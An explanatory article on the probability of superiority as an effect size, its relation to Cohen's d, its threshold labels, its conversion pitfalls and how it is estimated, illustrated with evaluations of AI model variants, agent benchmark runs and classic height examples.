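# The probability of superiority as an alternative to Cohen's d when comparing AI system variants

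## What do Cohen's d and the probability of superiority measure?

Cohen's d and the probability of superiority are effect sizes, which measure how large the difference between two groups of scores is. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly drawn score from one group is higher than a randomly drawn score from the other, with a tie counting as half. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used both to compare treatments or groups of people. AI researchers use them to compare variants of a system, such as a model before and after further training or the same model with two different prompts.

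### The gap between two averages

Suppose two variants of a customer-support assistant each handle several thousand conversations, and a grader scores every conversation from 0 to 100. The old variant averages 70 and the new one 73. The averages alone aren't enough to tell whether three points is a big improvement, because that depends on the distribution of the scores, meaning how the individual scores are spread around each average.

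The usual measure of a distribution's width is the standard deviation (SD), the square root of the average squared distance between a score and the mean. In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve that many measurements roughly follow, about 68% of scores lie within one SD of the mean. Suppose the assistant's scores are normal, with a mean of 70 for the old variant and 73 for the new one. If both variants have an SD of 3, about two-thirds of the old variant's conversations score between 67 and 73, and an average conversation with the new variant scores higher than 84% of the old ones. If both have an SD of 15, about two-thirds of the old scores lie between 55 and 85. The two distributions then overlap almost completely, and an average conversation with the new variant scores higher than only 58% of the old ones.

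In AI evaluations, the scatter arises at two levels, between items and between runs. An item is one question, prompt or task, and item scores differ largely because some items are harder than others. A run is one complete repetition of an evaluation or of a training procedure, and it gives one overall score. Run scores differ because of chance, for instance when a model picks its words partly at random. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric language models, describes running each model three times on every benchmark and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, but on one benchmark of only 100 questions the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points. A two-point lead on that benchmark could easily be luck, though it would exceed the usual variation between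 runs on most of the others.

Scores also vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers retrained a model with the same data and settings, again changing only the seed. Their benchmark had 1,000 items, and the choice of items gave each score a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. A paper that trains each variant once and reports only the margin from the choice of items therefore leaves out the larger source of error.

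### Cohen's d

Cohen's d takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who wanted a measure of difference that did not depend on the units of any particular test. It divides the gap between the two means by the standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two mean scores. The two variants seldom have exactly the same standard deviation, so s is a pooled value that combines both. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), a study of bias in automated evaluation, gives the usual formula:

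s = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. When both variants have the same number of scores, the formula reduces to the square root of the average of s₁² and s₂². Cohen's d has no units because it divides points by points, so it does not change if the grader switches from a 100-point scale to a 10-point one. It is positive when the first variant has the higher mean and negative when the second does, and it has no upper limit. For the support assistant, d is 3/3 = 1 in the narrow case and 3/15 = 0.2 in the wide one.

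Published run scores give examples of d in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that a model must fix. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. An agent built on Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of the problems on average at its usual temperature (SD 1.4) and 22.3% at temperature zero (SD 1.8). The pooled standard deviation is √((1.4² + 1.8²)/2) ≈ 1.6, so d is about 1. For Devstral-2, the averages were 63.5% and 63.8%, and d is about 0.2. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in both conditions, so d is 11.

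These values of d are for runs, and the same experiment gives a very different value for items. A single attempt at a problem scores either 0 or 100%, and with a success rate near 23%, the standard deviation of these scores is about 42 points. Dividing the Qwen agent's lead of 1.6 points by that standard deviation gives a d of about 0.04. Both values are correct, but a d is close to meaningless unless it is reported with the kind of score it was computed from.

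### Effect size and statistical significance

A significance test assesses whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the observed difference. It gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two variants were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when this probability is below 5%. The statistical primer in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) distinguishes the p-value, which bears on whether a difference is reliably nonzero, from d, which measures how big it is.

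The p-value, unlike the effect size, depends heavily on the number of scores. For the support assistant with the standard deviation of 15, if each variant handles 50 conversations, a three-point gap has a p-value of about 0.32, which is not statistically significant. If each handles 5,000, the p-value falls far below one in a billion. The effect size is 0.2 in both cases. In *Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size*, Metsämuuronen (2025) notes that a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference significant, whereas the magnitude of an effect size is largely independent of sample size. He gives this as the main reason leading journals in education and psychology began to require effect sizes beside significance tests.

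The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* gives the example of 19-year-olds, who grow by about a centimetre on average over the following year. A large study would detect this growth reliably, but it is too small to matter to a 19-year-old buying clothes. Conversely, it is a mistake to trust a large d from a few scores, because it may shrink or vanish when more are collected.

AI researchers have been slow to report either number. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Arawjo's software for analysing evaluations prioritises effect sizes and confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values) over significance tests, but still offers the tests because many journals expect them.

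### The probability of superiority

Let X be a score drawn at random from the first variant and Y a score drawn at random, and independently, from the second. The probability of superiority is

P(X > Y) + ½P(X = Y)

that is, the chance that X is higher plus half the chance that the two are equal. It runs from 0, when every score of the first variant is lower than every score of the second, to 1, when every score is higher. A value of 0.5 means that neither variant is favoured. Swapping the variants turns a value of 0.7 into 0.3.

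The second term matters whenever scores can tie. Exact ties almost never happen on a finely graded scale, so the term is close to zero there, but many AI evaluations score each item as a pass or a fail. Suppose that two variants both pass 80% of items. The first wins a random pairing only when it passes and the other fails, which happens 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. Taken alone, that 16% would make the first variant look much worse, but the second also wins 16% of the time, and the remaining 68% of pairings are ties. Adding half of the ties gives 16% + 34% = 50%, the correct value for two equal variants. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019) make the same point more generally in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*. If P(X > Y) is 0.4 and ties are possible, that number alone is not enough to tell which group tends to score higher.

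Given two sets of scores, one can find the probability of superiority by comparing every score in one set with every score in the other and counting the wins and ties. With only means and standard deviations, one can calculate it by assuming that both distributions are normal. The standard example, from the psychologists Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong, uses the heights of young American adults. *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) reports that men average 69.7 inches with a standard deviation of 2.8, and women 64.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.6. If both distributions are normal, a randomly chosen man has about a 92% chance of being taller than a randomly chosen woman.

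The man is taller when his height minus the woman's is above zero. The mean of this difference is 69.7 − 64.3 = 5.4 inches. The squared standard deviations of independent quantities add when you subtract one from the other, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.82 inches. The difference between independent normal quantities is also normal, so the probability that the man is taller is the share of a normal distribution above a point 5.4/3.82 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations below its mean.

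The last step uses Φ (the Greek capital phi), the normal cumulative distribution function. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 0.5, because half of the distribution lies below the mean, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) about 0.98. Because the curve is symmetrical, the share above a point 1.41 standard deviations below the mean is the same as the share below a point 1.41 above it. The answer is thus

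Φ(5.4 / √(2.8² + 2.6²)) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

In 92 of 100 random pairs of a man and a woman, the man is taller. This figure is easy to confuse with the share of men who are taller than the average woman, which is larger, about 97%, because it leaves out the variation in women's heights.

Cohen's d for the same data is 5.4/2.70 = 2.00, and dividing it by √2 gives the 1.41 that went into Φ. The pooled standard deviation depends slightly on the mix of men and women in the sample, because men's heights vary slightly more. Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, calculate that d would be 1.93 in a sample almost entirely of men and 2.08 in one almost entirely of women, while the probability of superiority would stay at 0.92. McGraw and Wong also applied their measure to smaller differences between the sexes, finding that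 a random man outweighs a random woman 78% of the time and that a random male candidate outscores a random female one on the mathematics section of the ACT, an American college admission test, 63% of the time.

The same calculation for the support assistant gives a probability of 0.76 when the standard deviation is 3 and 0.56 when it is 15. With the larger standard deviation, the old variant still wins about 44 of every 100 random pairings. The probability for DeepSWE-preview can be computed without assuming normal distributions. Its worst run at the usual temperature solved 28.8% of the problems and its best run at temperature zero solved 21.4%, so the usual temperature won every possible pairing of runs and the observed probability is exactly 1.

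### One measure under many names

Statisticians usually trace the probability of superiority to Wolfe and Hogg's *On Constructing Statistics and Reporting Data*, published in *The American Statistician* in 1971. McGraw and Wong coined the term "common language effect size" for it in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1992. According to *Common-language effect sizes* (Vanhove, 2016), they defined it as the probability that a random score from one distribution will exceed a random score from another. They argued that people without statistical training would understand this number more easily than the alternatives. Wuensch, who teaches the measure, is unsure about this because such people have some odd ideas about probability.

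Two years later, Grissom (1994), in *Probability of the Superior Outcome of One Treatment Over Another*, urged psychologists to report the measure in applied research. Metsämuuronen credits him with the name "probability of superiority", but Ruscio and Gera cite a 2012 textbook by Grissom and Kim for the phrase. McGraw and Wong had designed their version for continuous, normally distributed scores. In 2000, András Vargha and Harold Delaney removed that restriction with a measure called A, which counts ties as half, as in the definition above.

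Some fields use other names or scales for the probability of superiority. Cliff's delta, which Norman Cliff proposed in 1993, is the chance that X is higher minus the chance that Y is higher. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals twice the probability of superiority minus one, so a probability of 0.56 becomes a delta of 0.12. With only two groups, the rank-biserial correlation, which Edward Cureton introduced in 1956, is the same number as Cliff's delta. Medical statisticians call the probability of superiority the probabilistic index, a term from *Probabilistic index* (2006). In machine learning, the same quantity is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard score for classifiers that gives the probability that a classifier rates a random positive case above a random negative one.

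| Name | Where it comes from | Value when neither side is favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Common-language effect size (CL) | McGraw and Wong, 1992 | 0.5 |
| Probability of superiority (PS) | Grissom, 1994 | 0.5 |
| Vargha and Delaney's A, stochastic superiority | Vargha and Delaney, 2000; common in software engineering | 0.5 |
| Probabilistic index | Medical statistics, 2006 | 0.5 |
| Probability of improvement | Reinforcement learning, usually averaged over tasks | 0.5 |
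| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Evaluation of classifiers | 0.5 |
| Cliff's delta, dominance statistic | Cliff, 1993 | 0 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | Cureton, 1956 | 0 |

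## What do "small", "medium" and "large" become as probabilities?

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is "small", 0.5 is "medium" and 0.8 is "large". If the scores follow normal distributions, these values correspond to probabilities of superiority of about 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71. A variant with a "large" advantage therefore scores lower in about 29 of every 100 random pairings.

### From d to a probability

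The calculation for men's and women's heights needed two means and two standard deviations. When both groups have the same standard deviation, it needs only d.

Suppose that the scores of two variants are normal, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. Draw one score from each, X and Y. The first variant wins when X − Y is above zero. The mean of X − Y is μ₁ − μ₂, and its standard deviation, by the same rule as for the heights, is √(σ² + σ²) = σ√2. The difference is itself normal, so the chance that it is above zero is

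P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ√2))

Since (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ is Cohen's d, this is the same as

P = Φ(d/√2)

Cohen's d divides the difference between the means by the standard deviation of single scores. The √2 is needed because both scores in a random pair vary, which makes the standard deviation of their difference about 41% larger.

| Cohen's d | Label | Probability of superiority | Wins and losses in 1,000 random pairings |
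|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 0.556 | 556 and 444 |
| 0.5 | medium | 0.638 | 638 and 362 |
| 0.8 | large | 0.714 | 714 and 286 |
| 1 | large | 0.760 | 760 and 240 |
| 2 | large | 0.921 | 921 and 79 |
| 3 | large | 0.983 | 983 and 17 |

Kitchenham and Madeyski obtained the same figures by simulation in the supplement to *Recommendations for Analysing and Meta-Analysing Small Sample Size Software Engineering Experiments*. They generated ten million normally distributed scores for each of two groups and found probabilities of 0.556, 0.638 and 0.714 for Cohen's small, medium and large effects.

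The probability of superiority rises almost in a straight line at first, by about 0.028 for every 0.1 of d, and flattens as it approaches 1. Raising d from 0 to 1 adds 26 wins per 100 pairings, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 6. "Large" has no upper limit, so it covers variants that win anywhere from 71% to 100% of pairings.

The formula also works backwards:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a given share of a normal distribution lies. McGraw and Wong's 63% for the ACT mathematics section converts to a d of √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.63) ≈ √2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.47, slightly under "medium". A probability of 0.75, which some machine learning researchers require before they call an improvement meaningful, corresponds to a d of 0.95. DeepSWE-preview's runs gave a probability of exactly 1, which corresponds to no finite d.

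### Where the labels came from

Cohen introduced the labels to help psychologists plan studies. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. In the prefaces to *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988), Cohen recalls that most behavioural scientists he taught and advised could not state the power of their own studies and did not know it could be calculated. His 1962 survey of one volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology* calculated each study's power to detect small, medium and large effects. The average for medium effects was 48%. He later changed the definitions of the three sizes slightly.

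To calculate power, a researcher has to assume an effect size, but may have none in mind when the question is new. The labels supplied default sizes, and the choice among them greatly changes how many people a study needs. Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis*, calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an effect requires 64 people in each group for a d of 0.5, but 392 for a d of 0.2.

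Cohen tied each label to a familiar difference in height. "Small" is roughly the difference between 15- and 16-year-old girls, which is hard to notice. "Medium" is the difference between 14- and 18-year-old girls, which he described as "visible to the naked eye", and "large" is the difference between 13- and 18-year-old girls. If heights are normal, a random 16-year-old girl is taller than a random 15-year-old about 56% of the time. A random 18-year-old is taller than a random 14-year-old 64% of the time and taller than a random 13-year-old 71% of the time. People can see this last difference even though the younger girl is taller in 29 pairs out of 100, because they notice it mostly by comparing whole school classes, and the average height of a class varies far less than the height of one girl.

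Cohen meant these values as a fallback. Altoè and colleagues quote his warning that "small", "medium" and "large" are relative to the area of behavioural science, and even to the content and method of the particular study. Researchers in an established field usually know how widely scores vary and can work out from the context which difference would matter. Ventura-León's short guide for psychologists, *Otras formas de entender la d de Cohen* (2018), cites Cohen's admission that setting such values was full of dangers. For Ventura-León, the main danger is that researchers will treat the cut-offs as rigid rules, as they have done with the 5% threshold for p-values.

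*Benchmarks*, an online chapter on interpreting effect sizes, says that benchmark values can guide expectations about how big an effect is likely to be, but that its practical importance depends on the context. To judge that importance, the chapter recommends translating the standardised effect back into the original units, such as points or success rates.

### What the labels can mean for a deployed system

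Some AI researchers apply Cohen's three values unchanged. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five language models 68 questions in English and in Norwegian, requesting answers in one language or the other. For the English questions, answers averaged 428 words in English and 204 in Norwegian. The researchers report a d of 1.32 for this gap, a "large" effect, and values between 0.78 and 4.42 for individual models.

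Two of the models show how little the label reveals about the size of the change:

| Model | Average words, English answer | Average words, Norwegian answer | Cohen's d | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 171 | 126 | 1.52 | large |
| Phi-4 | 324 | 214 | 0.78 | medium-to-large |

Phi-4's answers shrank by about 110 words and Claude's by about 45, yet Claude's change has the higher d because the length of Phi-4's answers varies much more from question to question. The reported values imply a standard deviation of about 140 words for Phi-4 and 30 for Claude. The probability of superiority also measures the gap relative to the spread, so Claude's change still ranks higher after conversion. If the lengths were normally distributed, the probability would be 0.86 for Claude and 0.71 for Phi-4.

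The result also depends on the unit of length. Across all five models, the Norwegian answers were 52% shorter in words but only 25% shorter in tokens, the fragments of text that models process, partly because Norwegian joins words that English writes separately. A company that pays for its model by the token would therefore save far less than 52%. A large d for length also doesn't show whether users prefer the shorter answers.

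*Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, 2026) uses the labels to describe the effect of further training. The paper tests whether language models favour biological or synthetic solutions to engineering problems. Each of its 50 prompts lists three biological sources of ideas, such as the structure of a mantis shrimp's club, and three synthetic ones, such as a patent database, and the model estimates each source's chance of success. The score is the average estimate for the biological sources minus the average for the synthetic ones. After training on passages from scientific papers about biology, a small Llama model moved from −0.141 to −0.009. Northen and Wang report a d of 0.87, a "large effect", which corresponds to a probability of superiority of 0.73 if the scores are normal. If d were calculated from the spread of the changes on individual prompts, it would be about 0.60, or "medium".

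The raw scores are easier to interpret than the label. The model went from favouring synthetic sources by 14 percentage points to favouring neither. Northen and Wang treat any score within 0.05 of zero as neutral. That cutoff is also a judgement, but readers can consider whether five percentage points would change an engineer's decision, which they can't do with a d of 0.8.

Cohen's labels also cause problems for a team deciding whether to deploy a new variant, partly because d depends on the kind of score. The Qwen agent's lead is "large" when d is calculated from whole runs but well below "small" when it is calculated from single attempts.

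Noise in the measurement also lowers d, as Altoè and colleagues point out. The support assistant's new variant leads by three points with a standard deviation of 15, so d is 0.2. If a less careful grader adds random errors with a standard deviation of 15, the total standard deviation rises to about 21. Cohen's d then falls to 0.14 and the probability of superiority falls from 0.556 to 0.540, although customers get the same improvement.

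Small samples push labels the other way. Altoè and colleagues consider a true effect of 0.2 and a study with 33 people in each group. The result is significant only if the estimated d is above 0.49 or below −0.49, and significant estimates are on average about three times too large. If researchers publish only significant results, a small effect will therefore usually appear as a medium one. The same arithmetic applies to an evaluation with 33 prompts per variant.

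The most serious problem is that the labels don't reflect what is at stake. Suppose the old support assistant resolves 85% of requests and the new one 95%. In a random pairing, the new one succeeds where the old one fails 0.95 × 0.15 ≈ 14% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4% of the time. The remaining 81.5% are ties, and adding half of them to the wins gives a probability of superiority of 0.55, below the 0.56 that corresponds to "small". Yet failures drop by two-thirds, from 15 in 100 requests to 5, which a support team would surely notice.

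A label therefore describes, at most, how big a difference is relative to the spread of scores in one evaluation. Altoè and colleagues advise researchers to set their own criteria based on the study's aims, costs and benefits. For the support assistant, that could mean deciding before the evaluation how many fewer failures per 100 requests would justify the cost of the new variant, then judging the result against that number.

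### Two sets of thresholds

According to Metsämuuronen, Vargha and Delaney set thresholds for the probability of superiority at 0.56 for a small difference, 0.64 for medium and 0.71 for large. These are Cohen's values for d, converted to probabilities and rounded to two decimal places.

Cliff's delta is twice the probability of superiority, minus one, so the matching thresholds for small, medium and large would be 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43. The usual thresholds are higher, at 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474. *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026), which tests a tool for understanding bug reports, credits them to Romano and colleagues. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes them as conventional and uses them to compare neighbouring tiers of AI models. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin,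 2026) audits chatbots' brand recommendations by asking the same question many times. It replaced Cohen's d with Cliff's delta because counts of brand names are skewed and often zero.

The higher thresholds come from a different measure. Cohen also described effects by U₁, which easystats' *Cohen's Us and Other Common Language Effect Sizes (CLES)*, the documentation for a statistical software package, defines as the proportion of the two distributions together that does not overlap. Picture two normal curves half a standard deviation apart, each with an area of 1. They share an area of about 0.80. Together they cover 1 + 1 − 0.80 = 1.20, and 1.20 − 0.80 = 0.40 of this lies under only one of the curves. U₁ is 0.40/1.20, or about 0.33. For any d, the formula is

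U₁ = (2Φ(d/2) − 1) / Φ(d/2)

The results match the usual thresholds for Cliff's delta almost digit for digit:

| Label | Cohen's d | Cliff's delta from the conversion | U₁ | Usual threshold for Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.33 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, equate a Cliff's delta of 0.33 with a d of 0.5, using reasoning they credit to Romano and colleagues (2006). A d of 0.5 corresponds to 33% non-overlap in Cohen's table, and Meissel and Yao interpret delta as a degree of non-overlap too.

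Cliff's delta is the share of pairings that one variant wins minus the share it loses, which is different from non-overlap. Suppose one variant scores exactly 50 on every item, while another scores 0 on half of the items and 100 on the rest. The two have no scores in common, so the non-overlap is complete, but each wins half of the pairings, so Cliff's delta is 0. For normal distributions, the two measures rise together but are not equal.

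Metsämuuronen's data also support the lower thresholds. He compared several effect sizes on 7,948 test questions, using each to measure the gap in scores between people who answered a question correctly and those who did not. One was Somers' D, which has the same magnitude as Cliff's delta for two groups. His fitted curve gives a Somers' D of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.43 at Cohen's three values of d, and the conversion predicts 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43. His data contained few very small effects, so the 0.13 is probably the least reliable of the three.

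Converted back to d, the usual thresholds for Cliff's delta are about 0.26, 0.60 and 0.90 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The difference is modest, and any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but the same result can get two labels, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which thresholds the researchers used. For example, a probability of superiority of 0.65 is medium by Vargha and Delaney's thresholds, but the equivalent Cliff's delta of 0.30 is small by the usual ones. The support assistant with a d of 0.2 has a "small" advantage on the probability scale and a "negligible" one on the delta scale.

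### When the conversion fails

Ruscio and Gera note that McGraw and Wong calculated their measure by assuming that both distributions are normal with equal variances. When this assumption is false, Φ(d/√2) can differ a good deal from the share of pairings that a variant wins.

**Skewed scores.** Response times, costs and answer lengths often have a long right tail, with a few values far larger than the rest. Kitchenham and Madeyski simulated such scores with log-normal distributions, in which the logarithms of the scores are normal. With d again set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the probabilities of superiority were 0.574, 0.695 and 0.845, compared with 0.556, 0.638 and 0.714 for normal scores. A few huge values inflate the standard deviation and so lower d, but the probability of superiority depends only on which score in each pair is larger, not on the size of the difference. A "medium" d for skewed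 scores can therefore correspond to nearly the same probability as a "large" d for normal ones.

The conversion can also overstate the probability. In another of their simulations, the typical score was the same in both groups, but one group had a longer tail. Neither group was more likely to win a random pairing, so the probability of superiority was 0.50. The long tail raised that group's average, however, giving a Cohen's d of 0.22, which converts to a probability of 0.56. For log-normal scores, taking logarithms before calculating d fixes this. The logarithms are normally distributed, as the formula requires, and they keep the scores in the same order, so every pairing has the same winner.

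Different standard deviations don't affect the conversion from d to a probability if both variants have the same number of scores. The pooled variance is then the average of s₁² and s₂², and the variance of the difference between two random scores is s₁² + s₂², which is twice as much, so the √2 in the formula still holds. When Kitchenham and Madeyski gave one of two normal groups a standard deviation 1.5 times the other's, they found a d of 0.393 and a probability of 0.609, as the formula predicts.

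The conversion gives the wrong probability when the two variants differ in both standard deviation and number of scores. Suppose a company tries a new assistant on 1,000 conversations while the old one handles 9,000. The old assistant averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and the new one averages 75 with a standard deviation of 20. The pooled variance is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 130, so the pooled standard deviation is 11.4 and d is 0.44. Later the new assistant handles 9,000 conversations and the old one 1,000. The pooled variance is now 370, so the pooled standard deviation is 19.2 and d is 0.26. The assistants have not changed, and the probability of superiority is Φ(5/√(100 + 400)) ≈ 0.59 both times, but converting the two values of d would give 0.62 during the trial and 0.57 afterwards.

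John Ruscio made the case for the probability on these grounds in *A Probability-Based Measure of Effect Size* (2008). Its value does not depend on base rates, meaning the share of all the scores that each group contributes. The correct conversion from d does need those shares, written p₁ and p₂:

P = Φ( d × √( (p₁s₁² + p₂s₂²) / (s₁² + s₂²) ) )

The numerator is the pooled variance, so the formula multiplies d by the pooled standard deviation and then divides by the standard deviation of the difference. When both shares are one half, it reduces to Φ(d/√2).

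The formula is easy to mistype. In the computer code in Ventura-León's guide, the square root closes too early. His example compares 20 people with depression and 17 without, whose scores have standard deviations of 4.55 and 9.11 and differ by a d of 0.55. The guide reports the code's result, a probability of 0.98, but the correct answer is 0.65. The conversion table is a useful check, since a probability of 0.98 requires a d of nearly 3 when scores are normal with equal spread.

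**Ties.** Pass-or-fail scores produce many ties and are about as far from a normal distribution as scores can get. If the pass rates are q₁ and q₂, wins plus half of the ties always come to

P = ½ + (q₁ − q₂)/2

The assistant that raised the share of resolved requests from 85% to 95% therefore has a probability of superiority of 0.55. Its d is 0.34, which the conversion would turn into 0.59. Under the simple formula, Vargha and Delaney's thresholds are also demanding for pass-or-fail scores. A "small" difference requires a gap of 12 percentage points between the pass rates, and a "large" one requires 42, so no new variant can achieve a "large" improvement if the old one already passes 60% of items.

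Coarse rating scales have the same problem in a milder form. Meissel and Yao compare teachers' ratings, on a four-point scale, of 30 pupils at one school and 25 at another. A third of all pairings are ties. Cliff's delta is 0.12, and d calculated directly from the ratings is 0.31. Meissel and Yao convert the delta into a d of 0.16 using non-overlap and conclude that the direct calculation overestimates the effect by 0.15. The inverse formula for normal scores gives 0.21, so about a third of the apparent error comes from the non-overlap conversion. The rest is uncertain too, because with so few pupils the 95% confidence interval for the direct d runs from −0.23 to 0.85.

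## How is the probability calculated from evaluation scores, and what can a few runs show?

The probability of superiority is estimated by comparing every score of one variant with every score of the other and dividing the number of wins, plus half the ties, by the number of pairs. This takes a few lines of code and assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. The estimate can still be badly wrong when there are few scores, and AI researchers often run each variant only three times. With three runs each, two equally good variants appear to differ by a "large" amount about 40% of the time, whether the difference is measured by the probability of superiority or Cohen's d.

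### Counting the pairs

Suppose a team runs variants A and B through an evaluation five times each. A scores 62, 65, 68, 71 and 74, and B scores 60, 63, 65, 66 and 70. Give A one point for each pair that it wins and half a point for each tie:

| A's score | B's scores that it beats | B's scores that it ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 60 | none | 1 |
| 65 | 60, 63 | 65 | 2.5 |
| 68 | 60, 63, 65, 66 | none | 4 |
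| 71 | all five | none | 5 |
| 74 | all five | none | 5 |

A collects 17.5 points from 25 pairs, so the estimate is 17.5/25 = 0.70. In general, with n scores for A and m for B,

P = (wins + ½ × ties) / (n × m)

The two means are 68 and 64.8 and the pooled standard deviation is 4.25, so Cohen's d is 3.2/4.25 ≈ 0.75. The formula Φ(d/√2) then also gives 0.70. The two methods agree partly because neither set of scores has outliers or a long tail, and partly by luck, since reversing one of the 25 pairs would move the estimate from counting pairs by 0.04.

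Comparing every score from variant A with every score from variant B suits scores that aren't naturally paired, such as the overall scores of separate runs. When both variants answer the same items, researchers can instead compare their scores item by item, which gives a different number.

Some researchers count a tie as a full win, which inflates the result. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared ways of training game-playing agents on 61 Atari games and defined the probability both ways, with a tie counting as either half a win or a full win. They present the full-win version, P(X ≥ Y), as a weaker measure, the chance that one method matches or beats another, and use the half-win version to claim that their method is better.

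In the example above, full points for ties raise A's probability from 0.70 to 18/25 = 0.72 and B's from 0.30 to 8/25 = 0.32, so the two add up to 1.04. The excess over 1 always equals the share of tied pairs, which is small for finely graded scores but can be large for pass-or-fail ones. Two variants that both pass 80% of items tie in 68% of random pairings, so each would seem to have an 84% chance of "improving" on the other. Game scores can also tie often. On the Atari game Adventure, every method that Chen and colleagues tested averaged 0.0. If every run scored zero, P(X ≥ Y) is 1 for each method against each of the others.

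You can't tell from the notation alone which version a paper uses. Chen and colleagues write P(X > Y) for the half-point version, although that expression literally excludes ties. A simple check is to calculate the probability in both directions, since the two half-point results should add up to 1.

### Mann–Whitney U and the ROC curve

A's 17.5 points are also the U statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, a common test for comparing two sets of scores without assuming normal distributions. The probability of superiority is therefore U/(n × m), so readers can calculate it from any paper that reports U and both sample sizes. They need to know which variant U belongs to, because some programs report the other variant's count, here 7.5.

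The test usually calculates U from ranks. All ten scores are sorted from lowest to highest and numbered from 1 to 10, and the two scores of 65 each get the average of their ranks, 4.5. A's scores then have the ranks 2, 4.5, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 32.5. If A's five scores were all lower than B's, their ranks would be 1 to 5, which add up to 15. U is the difference, 17.5. With 5,000 conversations per variant, this method requires sorting 10,000 scores instead of comparing 25 million pairs.

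The same number is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Many classifiers give each case a score and flag the cases whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold falls, the ROC curve plots the share of positive cases that the classifier flags against the share of negative cases that it flags by mistake.

The ROC curve treats A's five scores as positive cases and B's five as negative ones. As the threshold drops from above 74, the curve rises by a fifth each time the threshold passes one of A's scores and moves right by a fifth each time it passes one of B's. A and B each have a score of 65, so the curve moves diagonally there. The plot is a square of 25 cells, one for each pair of scores. The cells under the curve are the pairs in which A scores higher, and the diagonal cuts the tied cell in half. The area under the curve is therefore 17.5/25, or 0.70, the same as the probability of superiority.

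Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, use AUC in this sense, defining it as the chance that a program for predicting flight delays ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program, which they asked AI coding agents to improve, scored 0.715. A team that already has an AUC function can use it to calculate the probability of superiority by labelling A's scores 1 and B's scores 0.

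The p-value of the Mann–Whitney test is less useful than U itself. The test checks whether both sets of scores come from the same distribution, but two variants can have very different distributions even when neither is more likely to score higher, as when one always scores 50 and the other scores 0 or 100 equally often. *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables* reports simulations of this problem with outcomes of 0, 1 and 2. When the distributions differed, especially with groups of unequal size, the test's false positive rate was sometimes well above the intended rate and sometimes below it.

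### Confidence intervals

With five runs per variant, an estimate of 0.70 could easily come from two variants that perform equally well. A confidence interval shows how much the estimate might be off. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The percentile bootstrap simulates these repetitions by resampling the existing scores. It draws five scores at random from A's five with replacement, so a score can appear more than once or not at all. It does the same for B and calculates the probability of superiority from the two samples. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval. Chen and colleagues used a bootstrap for their intervals, with at least five training runs per method on each game.

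For the example, the bootstrap interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1. The upper end is exactly 1 because every A score beats every B score in about 3.5% of the redraws.

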